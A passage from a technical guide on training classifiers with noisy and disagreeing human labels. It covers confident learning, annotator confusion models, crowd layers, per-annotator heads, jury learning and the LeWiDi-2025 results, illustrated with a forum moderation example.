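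Which method worked best also depended on the kind of noise. When 40% of labels were flipped at random, early-learning regularisation scored 55.6% on the skin images, ten points above ordinary training. When the wrong labels were similar-looking diagnoses, it scored 53.3%, no better than ordinary training. The best method for that kind of noise scored 56.7% and kept only items whose label matched the prediction of a simpler model.

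Some memorisation is useful. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, describe Feldman's argument that many kinds of item appear only once or twice in a dataset, so a network can get them right only by memorising individual examples. They penalised a network whenever its features could identify single training items. This raised test accuracy by 1.5 points on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-100 even a mild penalty lowered it. The two tests used different networks, so the datasets may not fully explain the difference.

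### Confident learning

Confident learning looks for wrong labels by comparing each label with the predictions of a model that wasn't trained on that item. For example, the project can split its data into four parts and train four models, each on three of the parts, to predict the labels in the fourth. The threshold for each class is the average probability that the models give that class on items labelled with it. An item labelled "allowed" counts as mislabelled if its probability of "violates" reaches the "violates" threshold and its probability of "allowed" is below the "allowed" threshold. Counting these cases gives an estimate of the noise matrix, and the project can drop or recheck the items. Using separate thresholds gives some protection to classes to which the models generally give low probabilities.

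Suppose a dataset of 1,000 forum comments contains 100 plain insults, 50 quoted insults and 850 harmless comments. Every annotator mislabels 10% of comments by accident, and Anna supplies 60% of the labels on the quoted insults, the disputed group. If the models' predicted probabilities equal the label shares in each group, the thresholds are 0.52 for "violates" and 0.88 for "allowed". The method then flags every accidental error outside the disputed group, which means the ten plain insults marked "allowed" and the 85 harmless comments marked "violates".

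It also flags all 21 quoted insults marked "allowed", because 0.58 is above 0.52. Eighteen of those labels are Ben's and Carol's deliberate decisions, and the other three are Anna's slips. After the clean-up, every remaining label on a quoted insult is "violates". A model trained on them would apply Anna's rule with complete confidence, and the cleaned file would not show that the annotators had disagreed. The forum should therefore read the 116 flagged comments before deleting any, because the 21 quoted insults among them would be hard to miss.

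### Human errors and pretrained networks

Most of the older results come from networks trained from scratch on randomly flipped labels. Projects now usually start from a pretrained network and use labels with human errors. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, tested this combination by fine-tuning pretrained image networks until they had fitted at least 99% of the wrong labels. The wrong labels then had losses almost as low as the right ones.

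Their method uses the change each label would make to the network's parameters. Fitting a label shrinks that change but leaves its pattern largely intact. A cat labelled "dog" produces a pattern unlike those of real dogs, and relabelling it "cat" produces a pattern like those of other cats. The method flags a label when switching to another class would give a better match. The table shows one network's accuracy before and after the researchers removed the flagged items and retrained it.

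| Training labels | Share wrong | All labels kept | Flagged items removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one person's label | 17% | 91.0% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10, random flips | 20% | 90.6% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10, worst human labels | 40% | 72.1% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10, random flips | 60% | 48.1% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-100, human labels | 40% | 68.9% | 75.7% |
| CIFAR-100, random flips | 60% | 54.1% | 86.9% |

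With clean labels, the same network scored 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 90.8% on CIFAR-100. On both datasets, data with 60% random flips gave a better model after cleaning than data with 40% human errors. The method caught most of the random flips but only 45% of the human errors on CIFAR-100. It caught 28% of the errors where people had confused two related classes, such as two kinds of tree. A method that scores well on random flips may therefore do little about the mistakes people tend to make.

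Confident learning did about as well as the new method. Averaged over 11 sets of noisy labels, accuracy was 90.3% after removing the items confident learning flagged, 90.2% with the new method, and 85.8% after removing the items with the highest losses. But confident learning needs four extra training runs and discards more correct labels. Of the items it flagged, 15% were correctly labeled, compared with 6% for the new method.

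Training only a small part of a pretrained network can also limit the damage, since a few parameters can't memorise much. *LiLAW* (2025) trained just the last layer for a version of CIFAR-100, and accuracy fell only from 81% with clean labels to 68% with 70% of labels randomly flipped. Giving easy and hard items different weights raised accuracy on the noisy labels to 71%. But accuracy can still fall sharply when the rest of the network is frozen. On Li and Wang's skin images, a small classifier on frozen features fell from 68.4% to 45.4% with 40% of labels randomly flipped. The losses of right and wrong labels also overlapped by more than half, so a loss filter could do little to separate them.

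A pretrained model can sometimes do the task without any labels, so the forum should check whether training on its noisy labels improves on that. *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, did better after noise-resistant tuning on unreliable labels than it had with no labels.

The evidence is less encouraging for text, which is what the forum has. Li and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, an early language model, on news articles of which 37% had the wrong human label. Once the model had fitted those labels, their method flagged at most 1% of the articles. On pairs of questions with 39% of the labels flipped at random, it flagged between 2% and 47%, depending on the training run. The top of that range is above the share flipped, although the paper describes its count as a lower limit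 on the number of wrong labels.

Wrong labels are easier to find early in training, at least for images. For the worst human labels on CIFAR-10, a randomly chosen wrong label had a higher loss than a randomly chosen right one 98% of the time after two epochs, but only 76% after 40. The forum should therefore save a copy of its model after the first epoch or two and use it to look for wrong labels, even if it keeps training the model.

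## Training on raw labels with a model of each annotator's errors

If the forum has kept every label and recorded who gave it, it can train a classifier on the unmerged labels and estimate each annotator's confusion matrix at the same time. Dawid and Skene's method estimates the matrices from the labels alone. Training a classifier also uses the comments, which helps identify wrong labels.

Suppose a comment reads "You are a pathetic liar" and has a single label, "allowed", from Carol. According to her matrix, she misses 20% of violations and correctly allows 95% of acceptable comments. If 10% of all comments violate the rules and nothing else is known about this one, the probability that it is a violation, given her label, is about 0.02. But if a classifier trained on thousands of other comments gives it a probability of 0.9, Carol's label lowers that only to 0.65, so her label is probably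 wrong. Comparing annotators could not have revealed this likely error, because nobody else labelled the comment.

### Whether to merge the labels first

Merging labels discards information even when all the annotators are equally good. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, analysed a simple two-class model trained either on all m labels for each item or on the majority label. If the model describes the labelling process correctly, the variance of the decision boundary it learns shrinks in proportion to 1/m with all the labels and 1/√m with majority labels. Going from 4 to 16 annotators per item therefore cuts the variance to a quarter with all the labels, but only to a half with majority labels.

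Majority labels also make the model overconfident. If each annotator independently has a 70% chance of flagging a certain kind of comment, a majority of five flags it 84% of the time, so the model learns to output 0.84 instead of 0.7, and adding annotators widens the gap.

Raw labels lose their advantage if the model gets the labelling process wrong, for example by ignoring differences in reliability between annotators. Adding annotators then stops reducing the variance, while results from majority labels keep improving at their slower rate. Cheng and colleagues show that good estimates of each annotator's reliability restore the faster rate, which is a reason to model the annotators rather than just pool their labels.

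In *To Aggregate or Not?*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022) compared upper limits on the error from training on separate labels and on merged ones. They concluded that separate labels are better when the labels are very noisy or each item has few of them. Their results on real labels are weaker than they suggest. With three labels per picture, 18% of them wrong, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.8% with separate labels and 89.5% with majority labels. They count this as a win for separate labels, but they interpret their significance tests backwards. The p-value was 0.71, so the gap could easily be chance. On CIFAR-10H, where the labels are more accurate and each picture had 49 of them, merging was significantly better, at 81.7% against 80.8%.

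Cheng and colleagues got the opposite result on 441 hard pictures from CIFAR-10H, but they scored their models against the annotators' own labels, which favors a model trained on all of those labels. On the full dataset, where more than 80% of pictures had unanimous labels, they saw little difference. The case for raw labels is therefore stronger for calibration than for accuracy. Keeping them requires almost nothing extra, though, and a project can merge them later.

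### Estimating the classifier and the annotators together

Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, put a classifier inside Dawid and Skene's model. With two classes, annotator j catches a violation with probability αⱼ and correctly allows an acceptable comment with probability βⱼ. The classifier gives comment x a probability p(x) of being a violation. Write a for the chance of the labels the comment received if it is a violation, and b for their chance if it isn't. If the annotators' errors are independent once the true class is known, a and b are products with one factor per annotator, and

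P(labels | x) = a p(x) + b (1 − p(x))

Training looks for the classifier and error rates that make all the labels as probable as possible. It alternates between two steps, as before. The expectation step calculates the probability μ that each comment is a violation:

μ = a p(x) / (a p(x) + b (1 − p(x)))

This is Dawid and Skene's formula with the classifier's output in place of the overall share of violations, and it gave the 0.65 for Carol's comment. The maximisation step re-estimates each α and β by the same partial counting as before, then retrains the classifier with μ as the soft label. In log-odds, the formula becomes a weighted vote:

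ln(μ/(1 − μ)) = ln(p(x)/(1 − p(x))) + c + Σⱼ yⱼ [ln(αⱼ/(1 − αⱼ)) + ln(βⱼ/(1 − βⱼ))]

Here yⱼ is 1 if annotator j flagged the comment and 0 otherwise, and c depends only on which annotators labelled the comment. The classifier's prediction counts as one more vote, and a very confident prediction can outweigh the annotators' labels.

As with loss filters, this is a problem for rare kinds of comment. If the classifier gives a slang insult a 0.05 probability of being a violation and Ben, who is right 90% of the time, correctly flags it, the probability rises only to 0.32. A second flag from an equally accurate annotator raises it to 0.81, so rare comments still benefit from repeat labels.

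Starting from the majority vote, as Raykar and colleagues do, also fails if every comment has only one label. The vote is then that label, so every annotator appears to be perfect, and the next expectation step returns the same labels. In *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) found that with one label per image, the procedure estimated that nobody made any errors. Khetan and colleagues' method for single labels avoids this problem.

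When each item has several labels, estimating the true labels and training the classifier jointly can work better than doing one after the other. Raykar and colleagues simulated radiologists labelling suspicious regions in mammograms, where biopsies had established the true labels. The classifier's chance of scoring a randomly chosen cancer above a randomly chosen benign region was 0.905 with joint estimation and 0.884 when they estimated the labels first. The simulated errors were exactly the kind the model assumes. With four real radiologists and 75 lesions in breast scans, the figures were 0.879 for the joint model, 0.828 for training on majority-vote labels and 0.909 for training on the biopsy results.

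### The crowd layer

With a neural network, the alternation takes a lot of computation because each maximisation step requires more training. Rodrigues and Pereira (2017), in *Deep Learning from Crowds*, found that one round per pass through the data usually worked, but the best schedule varied between datasets. They also proposed the crowd layer, which avoids the alternation. It sits between the classifier's output and the loss, like the single noise matrix in forward correction, but has a separate matrix for each annotator. Ordinary training adjusts the classifier and the matrices together. The forum then discards the matrices and uses the classifier's own output, p.

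For two classes, the model's prediction of how likely annotator j is to say "violates" is

αⱼ p + (1 − βⱼ)(1 − p)

Suppose the classifier currently outputs 0.6 for a comment that Carol has marked "allowed" and Ben has marked "violates". Carol's α is 0.80 and her β is 0.95. Ben's α and β are both 0.90.

| | Carol | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Label given | Allowed | Violates |
| Predicted chance of "violates" | 0.80 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.50 | 0.90 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.58 |
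| Loss | −ln 0.50 = 0.69 | −ln 0.58 = 0.54 |
| Change in loss per unit increase in p | +1.50 | −1.38 |

Carol's label pulls p down slightly harder than Ben's pulls it up, so p falls a little. If training used only these two labels and held the matrices fixed, p would settle at 0.57, compared with 0.5 under ordinary cross-entropy. The crowd layer's value is closer to Ben's label because Carol misses violations more often than Ben raises false alarms. Annotators who didn't label the comment contribute nothing.

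Raykar's model would move p the other way. Its expectation step gives μ = 0.74 because it estimates the true class from both labels together. The crowd layer scores each annotator's label separately and never combines them into an estimate of the comment's true class. This loses some evidence, but Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu (2023) proved in *Deep Learning From Crowdsourced Labels* that the method therefore doesn't need the annotators' errors to be independent.

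In the original crowd layer, the matrix entries can be any numbers, and a softmax turns the result into probabilities, so the entries are not error rates. With two classes, for example, an identity matrix describes an annotator who is right at most 73% of the time. The calculation above follows Tanno and colleagues' version, in which the entries are themselves probabilities.

Rodrigues and Pereira tested their crowd layer on LabelMe, a set of outdoor scenes in eight classes. They had 1,000 training images with about 2.5 labels each, and the workers were right 69% of the time on average. Training on majority-vote labels gave a test accuracy of 76.7%, Dawid and Skene's labels gave 80.8%, the alternating joint method 82.7% and the crowd layer 83.2%. Training on the correct labels gave 90.0%. Modelling the annotators clearly helped, but the half-point gap between the two joint methods is smaller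 than the typical variation between training runs.

### Different explanations of the same labels

Carol's "allowed" label also changes her matrix during training. It lowers her estimated α, as if she had missed a violation, and raises her β, as if she had been right. The model can fit a label by changing its prediction for the comment or its estimate of the annotator's error rates, and often the labels don't determine which.

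Suppose Ben marks 90% of plain insults and 10% of harmless comments "violates". All four of these solutions predict his labels equally well:

| Classifier's output for plain insults | Output for harmless comments | Ben's estimated accuracy | α + β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90% | 1.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 94.4% | 1.89 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 0.20 |

The first row is the truth. In the third, the classifier reproduces all of Ben's errors, so he appears to make none. In the fourth, the classes are swapped. Statisticians call such a model "not identifiable". Adding annotators doesn't solve this by itself, because simultaneous changes to every annotator's matrix can offset a change in the classifier.

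Raykar's model can rule out the third row if two annotators like Ben label the same insults. If they make errors independently, both flag an insult 81% of the time and they disagree 18% of the time. If they made no errors and the true labels were uncertain instead, they would never disagree. The crowd layer can't use this evidence because it doesn't account for which labels occur together.

Ibrahim and colleagues proved that the crowd layer's approach can recover roughly the right answer, apart from the order of the classes, if there are enough labels and two conditions hold. Each class needs some items that clearly belong to it and at least one annotator who reliably tells it apart from all the others. An almost perfect annotator rules out the second and third rows, because the model would have to raise that person's accuracy above 100%. With ten classes, each class could have a different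 specialist. With two, reliably telling violations from everything else means labeling almost every item correctly, so the forum would need a near-perfect annotator.

### The trace penalty

Tanno and colleagues deal with the ambiguity by adding a penalty to the loss:

total loss = sum of the cross-entropy losses + λ Σⱼ trace(Aⱼ)

The trace of annotator j's matrix Aⱼ is the sum of its diagonal, which is α + β for two classes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows with the annotators' estimated accuracy. Among solutions that fit the labels equally well, it is therefore smallest for the one that attributes the most noise to the annotators, which keeps that noise out of the classifier. In the table, the first row has a smaller penalty than the second and third.

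The fourth row does even better by this criterion, so the proof rules it out by assuming that, averaged over the annotators, each label is more likely on items of its own class than on items of any other class. Training starts with every annotator's matrix set to the identity, to stay near solutions that satisfy this assumption.

If the model fits the labels, each diagonal entry of the true matrix is a weighted average of one column of the estimated matrix, with weights that depend on the classifier's mistakes. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, and the largest entry in each column is assumed to be the diagonal one. The estimated trace is therefore never below the true trace, and the two are equal only if the classifier makes no mistakes.

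This requires that the model match each annotator's label frequencies exactly, which takes a lot of data, and that the errors depend only on the true class. *Learning Confident Classifiers in the Presence of Label Noise* points out another assumption, that no item is truly ambiguous. If even the clearest insults had only a 90% chance of breaking the rules, the third row would be correct, but the penalty would still favor the first, which attributes the ambiguity to Ben's errors.

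Tanno and colleagues tested the penalty on CIFAR-10 with four simulated annotators who were right 45% of the time on average, one of whom had the class names mixed up. With one label per picture, the results were:

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.0% |
| One matrix shared by all annotators | 59.9% |
| A matrix for each annotator, no penalty | 76.3% |
| A matrix for each annotator, with penalty | 77.7% |

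Most of the gain came from modelling each annotator's errors with a separate matrix, and the penalty added little. The penalty improved the matrices more when all four annotators labelled every picture, roughly halving the error in the estimates. On handwritten digits, accuracy dropped steeply once the annotators were too inaccurate for the proof's assumption to hold.

The method was also tested on 240,000 heart ultrasound images, labelled by six sonographers and two people without training. The estimated matrices separated the two groups without any reference labels. The test set included only images on which three more experienced sonographers agreed, so these images were probably easier than average.

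Ibrahim and colleagues propose two penalties that replace the trace with a determinant, which measures volume. One spreads the classifier's outputs as far apart as the labels allow, which again favours the first row over the second and third. It doesn't need expert annotators, but it does need a lot of data. The other spreads out the annotators' matrices, which favours the third row, so it suits projects that have a specialist for each class. Swapping the classes doesn't change the volume, so neither penalty rules out the fourth row.

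### Shared mistakes and harder items

A separate matrix for everyone treats each person's mistakes as their own, but many mistakes are common to a whole crowd. Chu, Ma and Wang (2020), in *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions*, found that 61% of the LabelMe annotators had labelled a street as "inside city". In a music dataset, 64% had labelled metal as rock. Their model, CoNAL, adds one matrix that all the annotators share:

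prediction for j = ω × (prediction from the shared matrix) + (1 − ω) × (prediction from j's own matrix)

A small extra network sets the weight ω from the item and the annotator. The shared matrix is estimated from everyone's labels, so it can capture a common confusion even if each annotator has met it only a few times. The weight also allows the model to represent the same annotator's errors differently on easy and hard items. However, the shared matrix creates another ambiguity, since a mistake can now be attributed to the crowd or to the individual.

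Sharing can also help with annotators who have given few labels. Chu and colleagues describe earlier methods that use the whole crowd's matrix for an annotator until that person has labelled enough items, or that group annotators and base each person's matrix on the group's. The forum could start a newcomer with the matrix of a group that makes similar mistakes, then adjust the newcomer's copy as their labels come in.

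Other models let the whole matrix depend on the item. *Disentangling Human Error from the Ground Truth in Segmentation of Medical Images* (2020) does this for people who outline structures in medical scans, and extends the trace penalty to matrices that change from one image to another. This requires the stricter assumption that annotators are right often enough at each pixel, so good performance on the easy parts can't make up for a shared mistake on a hard one. On the forum, annotators would have to be right often enough on quoted insults alone.

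Flexible models also need more data, and even a little extra flexibility can hurt. On LabelMe, Rodrigues and Pereira got 83.2% accuracy with a full matrix per annotator and 81.1% with one weight per class, but they ran into identifiability problems when they added more parameters to the matrix. They also trained a model to predict film ratings out of ten from about 7,400 ratings by 137 workers. Training on the workers' average rating gave an average error of 1.22 points. Modelling each worker's generosity with one number reduced the error to 1.13, but adding a second number for how widely each worker spread their ratings raised it to 1.16.

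Around 54 ratings per worker were apparently too few to estimate two numbers for each worker, and a matrix that changes with every item requires estimating far more. The forum should start with one fixed matrix per annotator and add to it only if doing so improves predictions of held-out labels. Better predictions of the annotators' labels still don't guarantee a better classifier.

### A rule that everyone shares

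Suppose the owners allow quoted insults, but every annotator follows Anna's rule and makes a mistake 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 comments, 100 are plain insults, 50 are quoted insults and 850 are harmless. Each annotator therefore flags 90% of both kinds of insult and 10% of the harmless comments.

If the classifier treats quoted insults as violations, a matrix with 10% errors fits each annotator perfectly, and the average loss per label is 0.33. If it treats them as allowed, a single false-flag rate for each annotator has to cover both harmless comments and quoted insults. The best rate is about 14%, and the average loss on the quoted insults rises to 1.76. Training therefore produces a classifier that follows Anna's rule and an estimate that every annotator is 90% accurate.

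A matrix that depends on the item can represent the correct explanation, that annotators wrongly flag 90% of quoted insults, but it can also represent quoted insults as violations that annotators miss 10% of the time. Both explanations have a loss of 0.33. The trace penalty assumes that annotators are right more often than wrong, which excludes the correct explanation.

CoNAL's shared matrix doesn't help either. If every annotator always called a street "inside city", the classifier would learn that the label includes streets, and the shared matrix would show no confusion. Chu and colleagues knew that people had mislabelled streets because they had reference labels.

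A moderator's spot check would reveal the problem, but adding 20 correctly labelled quoted insults to the training data would not fix it. With fixed matrices, the classifier's predictions could only fall somewhere between the moderator's labels and the far more numerous ones from the annotators, so the forum would still have to relabel the remaining quoted insults.

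## Predicting each annotator instead of a single answer

Most of the methods so far assume that each comment has one correct label. In a descriptive project, which collects people's own opinions, Anna's "violates" and Ben's "allowed" are both correct, so a model should predict how each of them would answer.

### Signal and error

*Beyond Consensus* traces this idea to Aroyo and Welty (2015), who questioned whether each crowd-labelled item has a single truth. It cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) for the argument that many texts support several readings, so people will disagree even when nobody has made an error. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) lists Plank (2022) among the works in favour of preserving disagreement in datasets instead of eliminating it.

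Merged labels can also be less consistent than each annotator's own labels. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes two sentences that contain the same phrase but go to different groups of annotators. Most of the first group find the phrase offensive and most of the second don't, so similar sentences get opposite labels. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation practice, adds that majority votes on subjective questions typically favour a Western, White, male perspective.

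However, the forum still has to delete a comment or leave it up, and a prediction that 37% of annotators would object doesn't determine which it should do. Some of the variation is also error. Abercrombie and colleagues' crowd workers changed about a quarter of their own answers after two weeks, and a model trained to reproduce every label is trained to reproduce those changes too. *Beyond Consensus* acknowledges that observed disagreement may mix real differences in perspective with confusion and fatigue. Slips also limit any model's accuracy. If Anna hits the wrong button 10% of the time, even a model that applies her rule exactly will mispredict about 10% of her labels.

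### From soft labels to separate heads

Training on soft labels is the smallest change. With equal numbers of labels from all three annotators and 10% slips, the output for quoted insults is again 0.37, which preserves the proportions but not who gave which label. Suppose that "Nice work, genius" leaves all three annotators unsure, and each flags comments like it 37% of the time:

| Comment | Soft label | Anna | Ben | Carol |
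|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted insult | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "Nice work, genius" | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The two cases need different remedies, but the soft label is the same for both.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues keep the annotators apart with a shared encoder and separate heads. The encoder is a language model that converts the comment into a list of numbers h, and each annotator j has a small output layer, or head, with its own weights Wⱼ and bⱼ:

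pⱼ(y | x) = softmax(Wⱼh + bⱼ)

The training loss sums the cross-entropy over the annotators who labelled the comment. Every annotator's labels train the shared encoder, but each annotator's output head trains only on that annotator's labels.

The crowd layer from the last section can't represent the top row of the table, because it gives each comment only one probability of being a violation. Anna and Ben both flag 90% of plain insults and 10% of harmless comments, so they have the same matrix and the crowd layer would predict the same answer from both. Separate heads take h as input directly and can respond to different features of the comment. They also keep the annotator with the most labels from dominating the predictions. If Anna supplies 60% of the labels on quoted insults, the soft-label model's output can rise to 0.58, but the three heads still predict 0.90, 0.10 and 0.10.

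Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested the design on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. A pool of 18 annotators had labelled the posts as hateful or not, with about three labels per post. To compare the design with ordinary training, they took a majority vote of the predicted labels. Precision is the share of flagged posts that the original majority called hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the model flagged.

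| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on majority labels | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 | 20.5 min |
| A separate model for each annotator | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 | 158.4 min |
| Shared encoder with separate heads | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 22.3 min |

Separate heads had the best F1 score and needed little extra computation, but they missed more hateful posts than ordinary training did. On a second dataset, of Reddit posts that 82 annotators had labeled for emotion, separate heads beat ordinary training on only two of six emotions. After the researchers dropped the 29 annotators with fewer than 1,000 labels, separate heads did better on four. The ranges of scores largely overlapped in both cases, so more accurate prediction of the majority label is a weak reason to use this method.

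The variance of the votes predicted by separate heads matched real disagreement more closely than standard measures of uncertainty from the majority-label model did. However, a single model trained to predict the amount of disagreement did about as well, so the forum doesn't need to model individuals if it only wants to send contentious comments to a moderator.

### Embeddings and clusters

A head on this encoder has about 1,500 numbers to learn, too many for an annotator who has labelled only 20 comments. An annotator embedding describes each person with a much shorter list of numbers, and one shared network combines that list with h to predict the person's label. If Anna's first few labels resemble those of people who flag quoted insults, training will place her embedding near theirs, and the model can use their labels to help predict hers.

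A model can also have one head for each group of annotators. Belay and colleagues train a head for each of their agreement-based clusters, using the majority label within the cluster. Their 40 datasets cover sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages, but they could compare clusters with individual annotators on only 15, because the others had too few annotators to group. With a shared encoder, heads for clusters beat heads for individuals on 11 of the 15. The average F1 score was 64.1 for clusters, 57.2 for individuals and 52.7 for training on majority labels.

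Failed training runs account for much of that gain. On Nigerian Pidgin sentiment, the majority-label model scored 23.5, almost exactly the score for calling every text negative, and the heads for individuals scored 25.1. On Mozambican Portuguese, the majority-label model scored 26.5, the same as calling every text neutral. Without these two datasets, the average gain of clusters over individuals falls from 6.9 points to 2.8.

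Belay and colleagues also scored every method against the overall majority label, so the results don't measure how well the clusters preserve minority views. If most people in Anna's cluster followed Ben's rule, they would outvote her before training began.

### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the model's user decide whose predicted opinions count. The user specifies how many seats on a jury, normally of 12, go to people with particular characteristics. The system draws annotators who fit, predicts how each would label a comment, and takes the majority or average. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition, then reports the median verdict and how often the juries disagreed.

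Suppose the forum has many annotators and knows which of them have ever reported abuse. Only 25% of those who have would flag a quoted insult, perhaps because they have had to quote one themselves, compared with 60% of the others. The owners use juries of 11 to avoid ties. The same trained model can then produce either verdict, depending on who is on the jury. If all the seats go to people who have reported abuse, only about 3% of juries flag the comment, and the verdict is "allowed". If all the seats go to the others, about 75% flag it, and the verdict is "violates".

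The system can also search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict, so the owners can see how much the verdict depends on their choice of jury. The all-reporter jury would flag the comment once eight of its 11 seats went to the other group.

Gordon and colleagues trained their system on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five of 17,280 annotators. The system uses an embedding for each annotator and for each group they belong to. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that gives one answer per comment. The improvement was largest for Black annotators, whose average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. With group information alone, the overall error was 0.81, so most of the gain came from learning about individuals.

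The researchers then asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries. In the 16 juries they could analyse, the share of people who weren't White was 2.9 times their share of the original annotators. These juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. This shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new verdicts were better, because there was no correct answer to compare them with.

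### The 2025 shared task

In a shared task, several teams build systems for the same data and the organisers compare the results. The third Learning with Disagreements task, which Leonardelli and colleagues describe, used four datasets:

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Items | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPICo | Whether a reply is ironic, in nine languages | 18,778 | 506 |
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | How sarcastic a reply is, from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 |
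| Paraphrase | How closely two questions match, from −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 |
| VariErr NLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 500 | 4 |

Teams could predict the distribution of labels on each item, the label each annotator gave, or both. For distributions over unordered labels, the organisers used Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. If a third of annotators label a comment "violates" and the model predicts 0.37, the shares for "violates" and "allowed" are each off by about 0.037, so the distance is about 0.07. For rating scales they used Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far each share would have to move. If everyone rates a reply 6, predicting 5 with certainty gives a distance of 1, while predicting 1 with certainty gives a distance of 5.

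For individual labels, they used the error rate or the average distance from the true rating as a fraction of the scale, so lower scores are better. These are the results for the three top-ranked teams and for a baseline that always predicts the most common label.

| System | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 0.316 | 0.239 | 0.362 | 0.345 |
| Opt-ICL | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
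| DeMeVa | 0.300 | 0.172 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
| twinhter | 0.319 | 0.228 | 0.080 | 0.124 |

Opt-ICL won overall for both kinds of prediction. Sorensen and Choi (2025) describe the system in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*. It shows a language model about 16 to 35 of an annotator's past labels, depending on the dataset, and has it predict how that person would label a new item. It then averages the predictions for the people who labelled the item to get a soft label. The runner-up, which Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, works in much the same way. The third-placed system, twinhter, fine-tuned a smaller model on pairs of texts and annotators, and did best on the two datasets with only four annotators. All three teams built their soft labels from predictions for individuals, so modelling people separately didn't seem to hurt even when only the proportions of labels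 mattered.

The annotators' past labels helped most. When Sorensen and Choi cut them to a single example, the error on paraphrases rose from 0.119 to 0.216. Removing the annotators' age, gender and other details raised it only to 0.122.

On irony, the winner got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, against 31.6% for always giving the most common answer, and no other team was significantly better than that baseline. The paraphrase and inference test sets had only 50 items each. The inference task also used the annotators' first-round labels, including ones they later rejected as their own errors, so a system could score points for predicting a mistake.

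### Whom the models predict well

These averages can hide poor predictions for people with unusual views. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. They measured how often each annotator disagreed with others who labelled the same text, and compared that with the algorithms' error in predicting that annotator's labels.

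The error was higher for annotators who disagreed more, even though the methods are meant to represent dissenters. Squared error, measured as a fraction of the squared rating range, was 0.025 higher for each additional standard deviation of disagreement. For yes-or-no predictions, that would be about 2.5 extra mistakes per 100 labels.

Some of this effect probably comes from carelessness. Anna and an annotator who clicks at random both often disagree with their colleagues, but only Anna's labels follow a rule that a model can learn. The disagreement score doesn't distinguish between them, but having each annotator label some items twice would.

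Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase agreement. This is good advice for a forum enforcing a rule, but in an opinion survey, such guidelines would make people easier to predict by discouraging them from giving their own opinions.

### Few labels, new annotators and privacy

Surprisingly, annotators who had given fewer labels were not significantly harder to predict, and the confidence interval is consistent with only a small effect. This is hard to reconcile with the Reddit emotion data, where the separate heads seemed to perform worse when annotators had few labels. One possible reason for the difference is that rare emotions left some heads with no positive examples. The new study was also correlational, and the researchers didn't test the effect of removing labels from the same person. For the forum, it would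 still be safer to collect more labels from each annotator than to collect a few from each of many annotators.

A model that uses a separate head or embedding for each annotator has none for someone who has given no labels. The shared task didn't test this case, because every annotator in its test data also appeared in its training data. A system like Opt-ICL could in principle use a new annotator's first few labels without retraining. Asking for those labels is probably better than guessing from demographics, which barely helped with new annotators in Orlikowski and colleagues' tests.

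Demographic groups are also a risky substitute because their members disagree. In the jury example, a quarter of the people who had reported abuse would still flag a quoted insult, and a model that gave the group one opinion would misrepresent them. *Beyond Consensus* warns that models with little data on a subgroup may fall back on stereotypes. NUTMEG carries this risk because it gives a single answer per group. Jury learning reduces it by predicting individuals, but the user still chooses seats by group, and a small group may have too few annotators to show its range of opinion.

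A model of each annotator is also a record of that person's opinions, which may cover politics, religion or race. Removing names offers limited protection if the project has only a few annotators and their colleagues know who they are. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that people can withhold data without getting worse predictions. If so, withholding labels may not keep a person's opinions private, because the model could guess them just as well without those labels.

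### Turning predicted views into a decision

Even if the model predicts Anna's, Ben's and Carol's labels correctly, the forum still needs a rule for combining the predictions to decide whether to remove a quoted insult. Under a majority vote, the comment stays up because only Anna's head predicts "violates". The forum would remove it if one predicted flag were enough, or if it removed comments with an average prediction above 0.3, since the average here is 0.37.

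Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues leave this choice to whoever uses the model. They suggest that a platform could flag a comment even when most heads predict "not hateful", if the heads disagree enough, because many of the hateful comments the model misses show this pattern. This makes sense if missing abuse is worse than removing a harmless comment. On this forum, it could remove posts by people reporting abuse, so the owners should check its effect on quoted insults before adopting it.

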